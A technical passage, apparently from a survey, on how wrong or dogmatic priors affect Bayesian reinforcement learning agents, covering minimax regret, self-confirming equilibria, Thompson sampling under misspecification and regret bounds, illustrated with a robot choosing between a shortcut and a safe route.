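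Recent methods update the sets as the agent learns. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with every type of threat that prior knowledge suggests and discards types as sensor readings make them implausible, so the agent becomes less cautious. If the initial set omits a type of threat, the method never adds it. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a credible interval and shrinks it over time to keep the controller stable. Its convergence to the truth depends on the usual conditions for Bayesian learning, and a prior that excludes the truth violates those conditions.

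Requiring that sets only ever shrink causes problems when the prior is merely doubtful. The mixture robot's standard deviation doubled over its first eight attempts as evidence against the expert came in, so its set should have widened too. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proves that its sets contract when the posterior concentrates, and handles misspecification with a separate correction based on KL divergence. Keeping the correction separate is useful because a posterior also concentrates under a false hard constraint.

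### What caution costs

Even an honest set can leave the agent worse off, because caution about an action can stop the agent from learning about it. Suppose the shortcut works 90% of the time, and a robot with a flat prior has got through on 9 of its 10 tries. Its estimate is 0.83, but the 5th percentile of its posterior is 0.64, so under the percentile criterion it takes the safe route, which yields a certain 0.7. Once the robot stops using the shortcut, its set for the shortcut never shrinks, and it loses an average of 0.2 a trip for as long as it operates.

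Petrik and Russell study agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where this can't happen. They mention that exploration methods build similar sets but plan for the best member instead of the worst. An earlier conference paper by Delage and Mannor, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, adds the option of paying for exploration to reduce the uncertainty.

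Guarding against high regret instead of low reward also helps. A robot that guards against low reward has no reason to leave the safe route, but if it guards against regret, it has to consider how much reward it would lose by staying on that route if the shortcut were good.

### Playing against the worst prior

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, set up this problem as a game. Nature picks a prior $\beta$ over environments while the agent picks a policy $\pi$, and neither sees the other's choice. If the agent maximised reward, nature could pick a world with no rewards at all, which teaches nothing about policies. The agent therefore minimises Bayesian regret,

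$$L(\pi,\beta) = \sum_\mu \beta(\mu)\,\big[U^*(\mu) - U(\pi,\mu)\big],$$

where $U(\pi,\mu)$ is the policy's expected reward in environment $\mu$ and $U^*(\mu)$ is the most that any policy could earn there.

With finitely many environments, states and actions, a known reward and a finite horizon, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the order of play doesn't matter:

$$\max_\beta \min_\pi L(\pi,\beta) = \min_\pi \max_\beta L(\pi,\beta) = \min_\pi \max_\mu \big[U^*(\mu)-U(\pi,\mu)\big].$$

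The lowest regret that the agent can guarantee in every environment equals the regret of the best policy under the worst prior, although the policies that achieve these two values can differ.

Suppose the shortcut's success rate is either 0.9 or 0.5 and the robot makes one trip. Taking the wrong route gives an expected regret of 0.2 in either case. The worst prior assigns each rate a probability of one half, and the robot's expected regret is then 0.1 by either route. But a robot that always takes the shortcut, or never does, can still have an expected regret of 0.2 if the prior is different. The minimax policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected regret of 0.1 under every prior. A policy that is optimal under the worst prior is therefore not necessarily minimax. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) stresses this distinction for agents that must cooperate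 with unknown partners.

Kleine Buening and colleagues searched for worst priors by experiment. With two actions of unknown success rates and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst Beta prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both actions, which is nearly flat with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number of actions, so no single default is the most demanding for every problem.

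They also generated five sets of 16 random MDPs. In every set, the minimax policy had a lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This confirms that the algorithm works, but the minimax policy is designed to minimise worst-case regret. A more demanding test used MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. The space of environments was infinite, and the researchers could only approximate a solution. They compared policies under six priors, including one concentrated on a standard benchmark. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across the six, but this doesn't guarantee that it would be robust under other priors.

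The proof covers only a finite list of environments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether it extends to Dirichlet priors. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions under extra conditions, such as continuity of the regret. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report an advantage for infra-Bayesian agents, which use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones and judge a policy by its worst case.

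Someone still has to choose which environments the method covers. The guarantee in the teamwork paper, for example, covers the partners in the training set. If the shortcut's rate is allowed to range only from 0.85 to 0.95, a robot that always takes the shortcut has no regret and never prepares for a rate of 0.5. Widening the range to run from 0 to 1 prepares the robot for 0.5, but the robot then gets no benefit from the expert.

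## Can a wrong prior keep the agent from seeing the evidence against it?

A soft prior loses influence as the agent observes more outcomes of an action, but an agent that thinks the action is bad may never try it. Berk's theorem, Bayes factors and the other results on how data overrule a prior describe what happens as data arrive, and may not apply when the agent's beliefs determine which data it collects.

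Under a soft prior, the robot corrects an optimistic expert's mistake, because every mistaken trip by the shortcut also gives it data about the shortcut. But it may never correct a pessimistic expert's mistake. If the expert says 0.45 to 0.55 when the true rate is 0.9, a thousand trips by the safe route leave the robot's beliefs about the shortcut unchanged.

### What one attempt is worth

Suppose the designer follows Cromwell's rule and puts 95% of the prior on the pessimistic expert's range and 5% on a uniform alternative. Both parts have a mean of 0.5, so the robot expects to lose 0.2 by trying the shortcut once. In return it gets some information, which can't be worth more than learning $p$ exactly. Knowing $p$ would change the robot's route only if $p$ were above 0.7, so for each later trip that knowledge is worth

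$$0.05\int_{0.7}^{1}(p-0.7)\,dp = 0.00225.$$

Recovering 0.2 at that rate takes 89 trips. Even an ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs the value of information perfectly, never tries the shortcut if it has fewer than about 90 choices left. Waiting doesn't help, because it learns nothing from safe trips and has fewer choices left after each one. If the robot discounts later rewards instead, it never tries the shortcut when $\gamma$ is below about 0.989, however long it operates. A robot with 80 trips loses 16 units of reward if the true rate is 0.9, even though it acts optimally given its prior.

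The real threshold is higher than 90 choices, because one attempt reveals much less than the exact value of $p$. The robot would need eight successes in a row before its estimate passed 0.7.

A simpler agent, which always takes the action with the best current estimate, never tries the shortcut, whatever its horizon. Another, Thompson sampling, draws one environment from the posterior and takes the best action in it. With this mixture prior, the draw is above 0.7 on 1.5% of trips, so the robot tries the shortcut about once in 67 trips until it learns more. It tries the shortcut this often because of the uniform part of the mixture. With a single Beta distribution that had 99% of its probability between 0.45 and 0.55, a draw above 0.7 would have a probability below $10^{-25}$.

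Under a hard constraint, the probability is zero. Sunmola's constrained optimistic agents wouldn't try the shortcut either, because their optimism stops at 0.55.

### Giving up too soon

An agent can also stop learning even when its prior is reasonable. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who chooses among a few prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The seller discounts future profit and balances profit against information as well as possible, but may still settle permanently on the wrong price.

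The result depends on early bad luck, since a short run of lost sales at the better price is always possible. After one, further trials at that price may no longer be worth their cost, because discounting limits how much the seller can gain from information. The seller then switches to the other price and has no reason to return as long as it sells about as well as expected.

The same thing can happen to the shortcut robot with a flat prior and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the shortcut on the first trip is optimal by a narrow margin, and under the optimal plan the robot abandons it forever if either of the first two attempts fails. The robot therefore has at least a 19% chance of abandoning a shortcut that works 90% of the time. Its prior gave weight to every success rate, and a few more attempts would probably have shown that the shortcut was good.

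### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Economists describe where such learning can end up with a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the long-run share of choices that go to action $a$. For each permitted model $\theta$, let $D_a(\theta)$ be the KL divergence of that model's predictions from the true distribution of outcomes when the agent takes $a$. The shares form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

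- every action the agent keeps taking is optimal under the belief, and
- the belief gives probability only to models that minimise $\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D_a(\theta)$.

The second condition is Berk's nearest-model result, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) set out the argument for one agent in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. They assume that permitted models vary continuously and never rule out something that happens. If the agent's actions settle down, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, its posterior concentrates on the models that best fit the resulting data. The action it settles on must then be optimal under some belief confined to those models.

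The shortcut robot has two such equilibria under false hard constraints. With the optimistic range and a true rate of 0.5, it always takes the shortcut and believes the rate is 0.85, the nearest permitted value. The data contradict this belief, but the robot can't act on them. With the pessimistic range and a true rate of 0.9, it always takes the safe route, whose reward doesn't depend on $p$, so every permitted value fits the data equally well. Nothing the robot observes contradicts its belief, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. If the designer adds a small uniform part to each prior, always taking the shortcut is no longer an equilibrium, but always taking the safe route still is.

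A false assumption about one quantity can also sustain a false belief about another. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a worker whose output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by an unknown return, plus noise. The worker overrates their own ability and never questions it. For illustration, suppose true ability is 1, believed ability is 2, the true return is 1, and the cost of effort $a$ is $a^2/2$, so that the best effort is 1. At that effort the average output is 2. The worker thinks ability and effort add up to 3, infers a return of 2/3 and cuts effort to 2/3. From the results at that level, the worker infers a return of 0.625 and cuts effort again. Effort eventually settles at about 0.62. Plenty of data doesn't correct the error, because each cut in effort produces results that seem to justify it.

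Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2. The seller assumes that demand falls along a straight line whose intercept is between 33 and 40 and whose slope is between 3 and 3.5. The true averages lie on a line with an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, outside both ranges. Sales at the low price lead the seller to expect 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100 instead of 68. Sales at the high price then make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the high price one time in 36. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that only a stricter kind of equilibrium, which they call uniform, can be a long-run outcome.

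*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) studies MDPs in which the agent considers a set of transition functions that may exclude the true one, as a false hard constraint does. Its definition of equilibrium also requires the long-run frequencies of states to be those that the agent's behaviour actually produces. Suppose the frequencies of state-action pairs settle and the best-fitting models agree about the pairs that keep occurring. The result is then an equilibrium if any of three further conditions holds: the agent believes the current state has no effect on the next one, the best-fitting models also agree about untried actions, or the agent's intended behaviour settles while it keeps visiting every state.

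Without these conditions, an agent that leaves some actions untried can settle into a stable outcome that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if its model is right. In Esponda and Pouzo's counterexample, an untried action may lead to a chance to gamble for a large prize. An agent whose beliefs never changed would find this action attractive. But reaching the gamble would reveal that it always fails, so an agent that expects to learn does not try the action. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that their approach is of limited use in problems with several states where the agent can learn about an action only by taking it.

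### When patience makes things worse

As the calculation for the pessimistic expert suggests, a more patient agent generally learns more when the prior includes the truth. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) shows that this can fail when the prior excludes the truth. The agent in the paper considers only two payoff functions possible, neither of which is the true one. It knows how noisy the payoffs are and plans optimally in continuous time. In the main example, a seller chooses among three prices. The table gives these prices in normalised units and the average profit at each.

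| Price | Profit under model 0 | Profit under model 1 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

If a seller believes model 1, they charge 1 and earn −1.3 on average, which is closer to model 0's prediction of −3 than to model 1's prediction of 1. The seller therefore shifts towards model 0, under which the best price is −1, but the results at that price favour model 1. At a price of 0, both models predict the same wrong profit, so the profits earned there can't change the seller's belief.

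An impatient seller eventually reaches a belief near one half, where a price of 0 looks best, and stays there. A patient seller never charges 0, because near one half it seems worth giving up some profit to learn which model is true. Sellers are patient in this sense if their discount rate is below $6/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise, and their price almost surely never settles. Under the true profits, 0 is the best of the three prices, and the patient seller earns 1 less per unit of time while trying to learn which model is true, although neither is.

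Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that an uninformative action can trap an agent, however patient, if that action is the best one under one of the agent's two models. The safe route is such an action for a robot that thinks the shortcut's rate is either 0.5 or 0.9. A more patient robot will try the shortcut even when it is less optimistic about it, but enough early failures will still make it take the safe route permanently.

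### Dogmatic priors

AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans optimally under a prior over all computable environments. Its prior gives every one of them a positive probability, as Cromwell's rule requires. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that such a prior can still lock the agent into almost any behaviour.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary prior of this kind. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. They then define the dogmatic prior

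$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ per step on average. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to yield more than $\varepsilon$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environment by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from $\pi$.

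Even a moderate belief can keep the shortcut robot from ever testing it. Suppose the robot believes, with a probability just over 30%, that one attempt at the shortcut would wreck it permanently. Even if the shortcut otherwise always worked, trying it would be worth less than 0.7 per trip, so the robot never tries it. Safe trips never change that 30%. Unlike the agent with the mixture prior, this robot would not try the shortcut even with a million trips left, because the expected loss from being wrecked grows with the number of trips left.

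Leike and Hutter note an exception for ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In these environments, a Bayesian agent whose effective planning horizon grows without limit eventually behaves optimally. The dogmatic prior discourages exploration by making the agent expect irreversible harm, and an agent that knows every mistake can be undone has no reason to expect that. The theorem also allows the prior to be chosen adversarially. It proves that assigning positive probability to every environment in the class is not enough to guarantee exploration, but it doesn't show that ordinary priors are this bad.

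### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling seems to avoid this problem, since it keeps trying any action that is best under some model that remains plausible. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out its long-run behaviour when none of the models is true. The paper gives a complete classification for two actions and two models, where the behaviour depends on which model each action's results favour on average, as measured by KL divergence.

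A robot must choose between an east and a west corridor. Its "east model" gives success rates of 0.8 for the east corridor and 0.4 for the west, and its "west model" reverses them. If the true success rate of the corridor the robot takes is above about 0.61, the results favour the model that gives that corridor 0.8, and if it is below, they favour the other model. Three patterns are possible when the two models have different best actions.

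| True rate, east | True rate, west | East trips favour | West trips favour | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | East model | West model | Settles on either corridor |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | East model | East model | Settles on east |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | West model | East model | Switches forever |

In the first row, which Dai and colleagues call self-confirming, the trips the robot takes when following either model add support for that model. Early luck decides which model the robot settles on. If it settles on the east model, it loses 0.2 per trip from then on. The second row is uniform dominance, where one model fits better whatever the robot does.

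In the third row, whenever the robot leans towards one model, it collects evidence for the other. The posterior therefore never settles, and Dai and colleagues prove that its distribution approaches a fixed spread between 0 and 1. In the long run, the two kinds of evidence must cancel. An east trip adds on average 0.113 nats for the west model, and a west trip adds 0.203 nats for the east model, so the robot takes the east corridor on about 64% of trips. This endless switching loses only about 0.018 per trip, much less than settling on the wrong corridor in the first row.

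Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. If the seller overestimates the response, prices eventually settle, possibly at the wrong level. If the seller underestimates it, prices may fluctuate forever, even though demand never changes. For more than two models, they give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for each kind of behaviour. They also suggest that an agent with many models will rarely fluctuate among all of them. If the models' errors are random and symmetric, the chance that the evidence can balance across all $m$ models is $2^{1-m}$, or 1 in 512 for ten models. More often, the agent would discard most of the models and end with one or a few.

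### Paying for the missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to force the agent to explore by taking a random action on some of its trips. This guarantees data, but the agent may still fail to learn from them. Suppose the corridor robot in the first row has settled on the east model, and the designer makes it pick a corridor at random on 10% of trips. It then takes the west corridor, which works 90% of the time, on 5% of its trips. Each west trip provides 0.514 nats of evidence against the east model, but each east trip provides 0.156 nats for it, and there are 19 times as many east trips. The robot therefore continues to believe that the west corridor works 40% of the time. Random choices would have to make up more than about 46% of trips to change that belief.

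Forced exploration can't help the shortcut robot either if its prior strictly limits the success probability to between 0.45 and 0.55, unless the designer also softens the prior. With the 95% mixture, 18 successes in 20 attempts raise the estimate to 0.83.

If the pessimistic expert is right, the robot loses about 0.2 units on each forced attempt. Trying the shortcut on 5% of trips therefore loses an average of 0.01 per trip indefinitely. Making attempts rarer over time reduces the loss. For example, a robot that tries the shortcut on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 10 attempts in the first 1,000 trips and loses about 2 units, but it would take much longer to discover a good shortcut.

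Optimism that extends beyond the constraint directs exploration to actions that might be good. The robot could value the shortcut at a high percentile of its mixture posterior instead of the mean. At the 95th percentile, the value is still inside the expert's range and the robot stays on the safe route, but at the 99th it is 0.8 and the robot tries the shortcut. It then gives up if either of the first two attempts fails, which again means at least a 19% chance of abandoning a shortcut that works 90% of the time. A percentile that rises with the number of trips would bring the robot back to the shortcut. But in a large MDP, optimism about everything the expert called bad would waste much of the expert's knowledge, since the robot would have to check every claim for itself.

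A designer can instead schedule a test of the assumption. The ratio $E_n$ suits this purpose because its limit on false alarms holds no matter how the robot decides when to try. After 18 successes in 20 attempts, the ratio for the pessimistic range is about 58, above the threshold of 20. If the true rate is 0.9, a test of 20 attempts has at least a 68% chance of raising the alarm. If the expert is right, the robot loses about 4 units by running the test. For a robot with 1,000 trips to make, the test is worthwhile if the designer assigns a probability above about 3% to a rate of 0.9.

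Under the 95% mixture prior, however, this test isn't worth running. That prior puts only 1.5% probability on rates above 0.7, so even perfect knowledge would be worth just 2.2 units over the remaining 980 trips. A designer who orders the test anyway either doesn't fully believe the prior or wants protection in case it is wrong. The decision to test therefore can't always be left to an agent that reasons from the prior being tested.

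All these losses assume that the agent gives up only one trip's reward when an attempt fails. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds bursts of exploration to Bayesian planning. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever prior it starts with. To do this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. An agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter, because its performance from then on, though poor, is the best still possible.

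Repeated trials are a bad way to test a claim that an action is dangerous. To conclude with 95% confidence that an action causes disaster less than once in 100 attempts, the robot needs 299 attempts without a disaster. If the true rate is exactly one in 100, the robot has a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster in those attempts. It may therefore be better for the robot to keep a pessimistic prior and never test it, even if the prior is false.

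The designer can still look for evidence without putting the robot at risk, using simulations, supervised trials at low speed or records from other machines. The designer can also test the same expert's claims about harmless actions. Under the hierarchical prior for the ten corridors, if the expert is wrong about all three harmless corridors tested, the probability that the next claim is right falls from 95% to 38%. That would justify paying for a better survey of a dangerous corridor, but it isn't evidence that the corridor is safe to enter.

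## How much reward does a wrong prior cost, and what limits the loss?

In the worst case, an agent with a wrong prior loses reward on every step for as long as it operates, because it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. Most wrong priors do less damage. For Thompson sampling, researchers have proved worst-case limits on the loss, based on the size of the prior's error and how long the agent runs. Over long horizons, some of these limits exceed the most that the agent could possibly lose. Other researchers have therefore built learning algorithms that drop or correct a harmful assumption while the agent is running.

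### When the true model is one of two

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study an agent with two actions and two candidate models, one of which is true. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $p$ the prior probability of the true model. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and the regret is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the better action. They prove that the regret is at most of order

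$$\sqrt{T/p}\quad\text{in general, and}\quad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\quad\text{when } p \text{ is close to } 1.$$

"Of order" means up to a factor that doesn't depend on $T$ or $p$. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the first limit ten times as large, and raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the second a tenth as large. Once $p$ falls to $1/T$, the first limit reaches $T$, the most any agent could lose. If a hard constraint excludes the truth, $p$ is zero and this limit is infinite.

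The proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. If $p_t$ is the posterior probability of the true model at step $t$, then the average of $1/p_t$ over possible histories is the same at every step, however the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose the shortcut robot's pessimistic expert predicts that the shortcut works exactly half the time, the true rate is 0.9, and the robot gives the true rate a prior probability of 0.05. Thompson sampling tries the shortcut with probability 0.05 on each trip, so on average the robot makes 19 safe trips and loses 3.8 units of reward before its first attempt. The average of $1/p_t$ stays at 20, so with unlimited trips the expected wait before every later attempt is also 19 trips.

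The robot does learn, but the average is misleading because a few unlucky histories account for most of the expected loss. After nine successes in ten attempts, the expected wait is only half a trip. If the first three attempts all fail, a 1 in 1,000 chance, the wait is about 2,400 trips.

Liu and Li also show that no better limit is possible. They construct problems in which Thompson sampling does nearly as badly as the limits allow. For a poor prior, the better action succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$, the false model puts that probability at $\tfrac12-\Delta$, and the other action always succeeds half the time. They set $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{8pT}$, which is 0.035 when $p = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$. The agent starts by taking the better action on 1% of steps, and at that rate it would try it about 100 times in all. Each attempt provides only 0.01 nats of evidence for the truth, for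 a total of about 1 nat, and the agent needs 4.6 to reach even odds. It therefore loses most of the 350 units of reward at stake. Narrowing the gap between the actions would reduce the loss from each mistake, while widening it would make the truth easier to discover.

The constants in these results are too loose to give a designer useful estimates of the loss. The upper limits apply when the two models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most a factor of $s$. For the robot's rates of 0.5 and 0.9, $s$ is 5. The limit for good priors then applies only when $p$ is at least 0.995, and it includes a factor of $s^4$, or 625. Liu and Li suspect that the dependence on $s$ comes from their method of proof.

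With more than two models, a cruder argument still bounds the regret. The regret averaged over the prior is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the true model's regret has weight $p$ in that average, so the regret under the true model is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/p$. Liu and Li conjecture that the correct order is $\sqrt{T/p}$ here too.

Giving up Bayes' rule doesn't by itself remove this sensitivity. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, an older algorithm that starts with a weight on each model and increases the weights of those that earn more. If the starting weights are the prior probabilities, EXP4's worst-case guarantee depends on $p$ in the same way as Thompson sampling's, apart from logarithmic factors.

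### When the whole prior is slightly wrong

A company that sends robots to many buildings has a different problem. Each robot's environment is a draw from some real distribution $P$, and the robots use a prior $P'$ that doesn't quite match it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that

$$\big|R(P) - R(P')\big| \le 2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B .$$

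Here $R(P)$ and $R(P')$ are the average total rewards of Thompson sampling with the correct prior $P$ and the wrong prior $P'$, both in environments drawn from $P$. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in each environment. The total variation distance between the two priors is $\varepsilon$, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions in an environment.

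The horizon is squared because one changed action can affect everything that follows. The argument compares an agent that has the correct prior with one that has the wrong prior:

1. After the same history, the chance that the two agents choose different actions is at most the distance between their posteriors.
2. Averaged over the histories that the correct agent produces, that distance is at most $2\varepsilon$. Some histories magnify the difference between the priors, but they are rare enough that the average stays small.
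3. Over $H$ steps, the chance that the agents ever choose differently is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$.
4. Once they have chosen differently, they see different data, and all their later choices may differ too. This costs at most $B$ on each of $H$ steps.

The bound is the product of the last two quantities. For a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 2 when $H$ is 10, where the agent could lose at most 10. At $H = 50$ the bound is 50, which equals the maximum loss. At $H = 100$ it is 200, which provides no information because the agent can lose at most 100.

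The actual loss is often far smaller than the bound. Suppose the shortcut works 90% of the time in 99% of buildings and half the time in the rest, but the robots' prior puts the rate at 90% everywhere. The distance is 0.01 and $B$ is 0.2, so the bound for ten trips is 0.4. These robots take the shortcut every time, so they lose 2 units of reward in one building out of a hundred, or 0.02 on average.

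The bound is useless for a single robot in a single building with a fixed success rate, because any prior that spreads smoothly over many rates is at a distance of 1 from a distribution concentrated on the true rate. The designer of a fleet cannot compute $\varepsilon$ without knowing the real distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by measuring the distance from the prior to a distribution that the agent chose.

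Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the squared horizon in the bound is sometimes unavoidable. They construct pairs of priors for which using the wrong one reduces Thompson sampling's reward by about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, a quarter of the upper bound when $B$ is 1. The construction requires many more actions than steps, a long horizon, and a distance between the priors much smaller than $1/H$. A news site that picks from thousands of articles for a reader who stays for ten clicks is closer to these conditions than a robot with two routes.

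The theorem also covers variants of Thompson sampling. For example, an agent can act more optimistically by drawing $k$ environments from its posterior and taking the action with the highest value in any of them. The bound is then $k$ times as large. Some Bayesian algorithms have no such bound. If an agent takes a certain action whenever the prior gives that action any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change the agent's behaviour.

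The proof doesn't depend on the problem being a bandit, so Simchowitz and colleagues extend it, with almost no changes, to partially observed MDPs, in which the agent sees only clues to the current state. Ordinary MDPs are a special case, so the result also covers false priors on transition probabilities. However, the researchers warn that estimating a prior on these probabilities from data may be much harder than estimating a prior for a bandit.

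In bandit problems, a fleet of agents could learn its prior by exploring during the first steps of many episodes, after which the designer fits a prior to the results. With success-or-failure rewards and Beta priors, the number of episodes needed to bring the fitted prior within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the horizon doubles, keeping the same bound on the total loss requires a quarter of the distance, and therefore 16 times as many episodes.

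In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per episode, the actions' rewards were correlated in two groups of three. Agents that learned the prior soon outperformed one that kept a wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory episodes, an agent that had learned both the averages and the correlations did about as well as one that had the correct prior from the start. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that, because its prior still included no correlations between the actions' rewards.

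### A penalty that doesn't grow with the horizon

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, reach a more useful limit for long horizons. Most of their paper is about agents that predict outcomes with a sequence model, but the result includes ordinary Thompson sampling with a wrong prior as a special case. Suppose there are $K$ actions, whose success rates are independent draws from a distribution $\nu^*$, and the agent's prior for each rate is $\nu$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per step over $T$ steps is at most

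$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*\,\|\,\nu)} .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, which shrinks over time. The second is the extra loss from the wrong prior, which is the same at every horizon.

The proof starts with the agent in a hypothetical simulator that draws environments from the agent's prior. The prior is correct in the simulator, so the standard guarantee for Thompson sampling gives the first term. Moving from the simulator's distribution to the real one can change the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

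With two actions and a KL divergence of 0.01 for each, the penalty is 0.1 per step. The loss from learning adds 0.083 per step over 100 steps and 0.008 over 10,000. With the same divergence, the total variation distance can be as large as 0.1. At that distance, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is uninformative from the fifth step onwards.

The two results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Simchowitz and colleagues compare the agent with a copy of itself that has the correct prior, while Cai and colleagues compare it with one that knows the best action. In the cases where the loss grows with the square of the horizon, there are many more actions than steps, so the first term above is greater than 1 and the newer bound is uninformative.

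The newer bound is infinite if the prior gives zero probability to something that occurs, even rarely. For the fleet whose prior is 90% everywhere, only the older bound is finite.

Cai and colleagues connect the loss from a wrong prior to the reason a good prior helps: the agent rarely tries actions that seem unlikely to be the best. If the prior is correct and gives an action less than a $1/T$ chance of being the best, Thompson sampling takes that action less than once on average in $T$ steps. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 steps, the guaranteed upper limit on regret is about 0.59 per step. The limit falls to about 0.16 if the prior gives only ten actions a chance above $1/T$. But if the prior wrongly gives the best action too low a chance, the agent may never try it.

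In one example, each action is labelled "safe" or "risky". Safe actions succeed half the time. Risky actions succeed with probability 0.75 or 0.25, and the two values are equally common, but the agent's prior gives the better value a probability of only $1/T^2$. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the agent ever chooses a risky action over a safe one is at most about $K/T$. With two actions, it loses an average of at least about 0.06 reward per step, however long it runs.

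This example confirms that the loss need not fade, but its prior is more than slightly wrong. The prior's weight on the truth shrinks as the horizon grows, and at 1,000 steps the penalty in the upper bound is about 1.8, more than the agent could lose. With a fixed prior that gives the better value a 1% chance, the agent would eventually correct its belief using the data. Cai and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why older theorems show the average regret of Thompson sampling falling to zero. In those theorems the environment stays fixed as time passes, while worst-case results allow the problem to get harder as the horizon grows.

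### Greedy and cautious explorers

The bounds apply to Thompson sampling and its relatives. Many other Bayesian agents explore through optimism, and how optimistic they are affects how well they cope with a bad prior. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) compares five such algorithms on a standard test, a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, but with probability 0.2 the chosen action has the other's effect. Returning to the start gives a reward of 0.2, and staying at the far end gives 1. The best policy is to keep moving forward, which yields a total reward of about 368 over 1,000 steps, but an agent that explores too little keeps returning to the start for the smaller reward.

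The table gives average total rewards when the agents had almost no prior knowledge and the researchers had tuned each algorithm's one setting.

| Algorithm | How it is optimistic | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| POT | Adds imaginary good transitions, in a number that adapts to the posterior | 347.5 |
| BOLT | Adds a fixed number of imaginary good transitions | 345.7 |
| BEB | Adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions | 342.3 |
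| MBIE-EB | Adds a similar bonus but uses no prior | 336.5 |
| VBRB | Adds a bonus based on the posterior's variance | 326.4 |

POT, which Kawaguchi and Araya-López introduced in the paper, was also the least sensitive to its setting. It made good use of accurate knowledge, needing only about a tenth as much prior information as BOLT to earn more than 350.

Then they gave the agents a misleading prior that assigned, with some confidence, equal probability to every next state. The ranking reversed, with VBRB doing best and POT worst. Kawaguchi and Araya-López attribute both rankings to how greedy each agent is. POT stops exploring early because it relies on its beliefs, which saves time if they are reasonable. VBRB is guaranteed to come close to the best policy in the real environment, and it explores more than an agent relying on its beliefs would.

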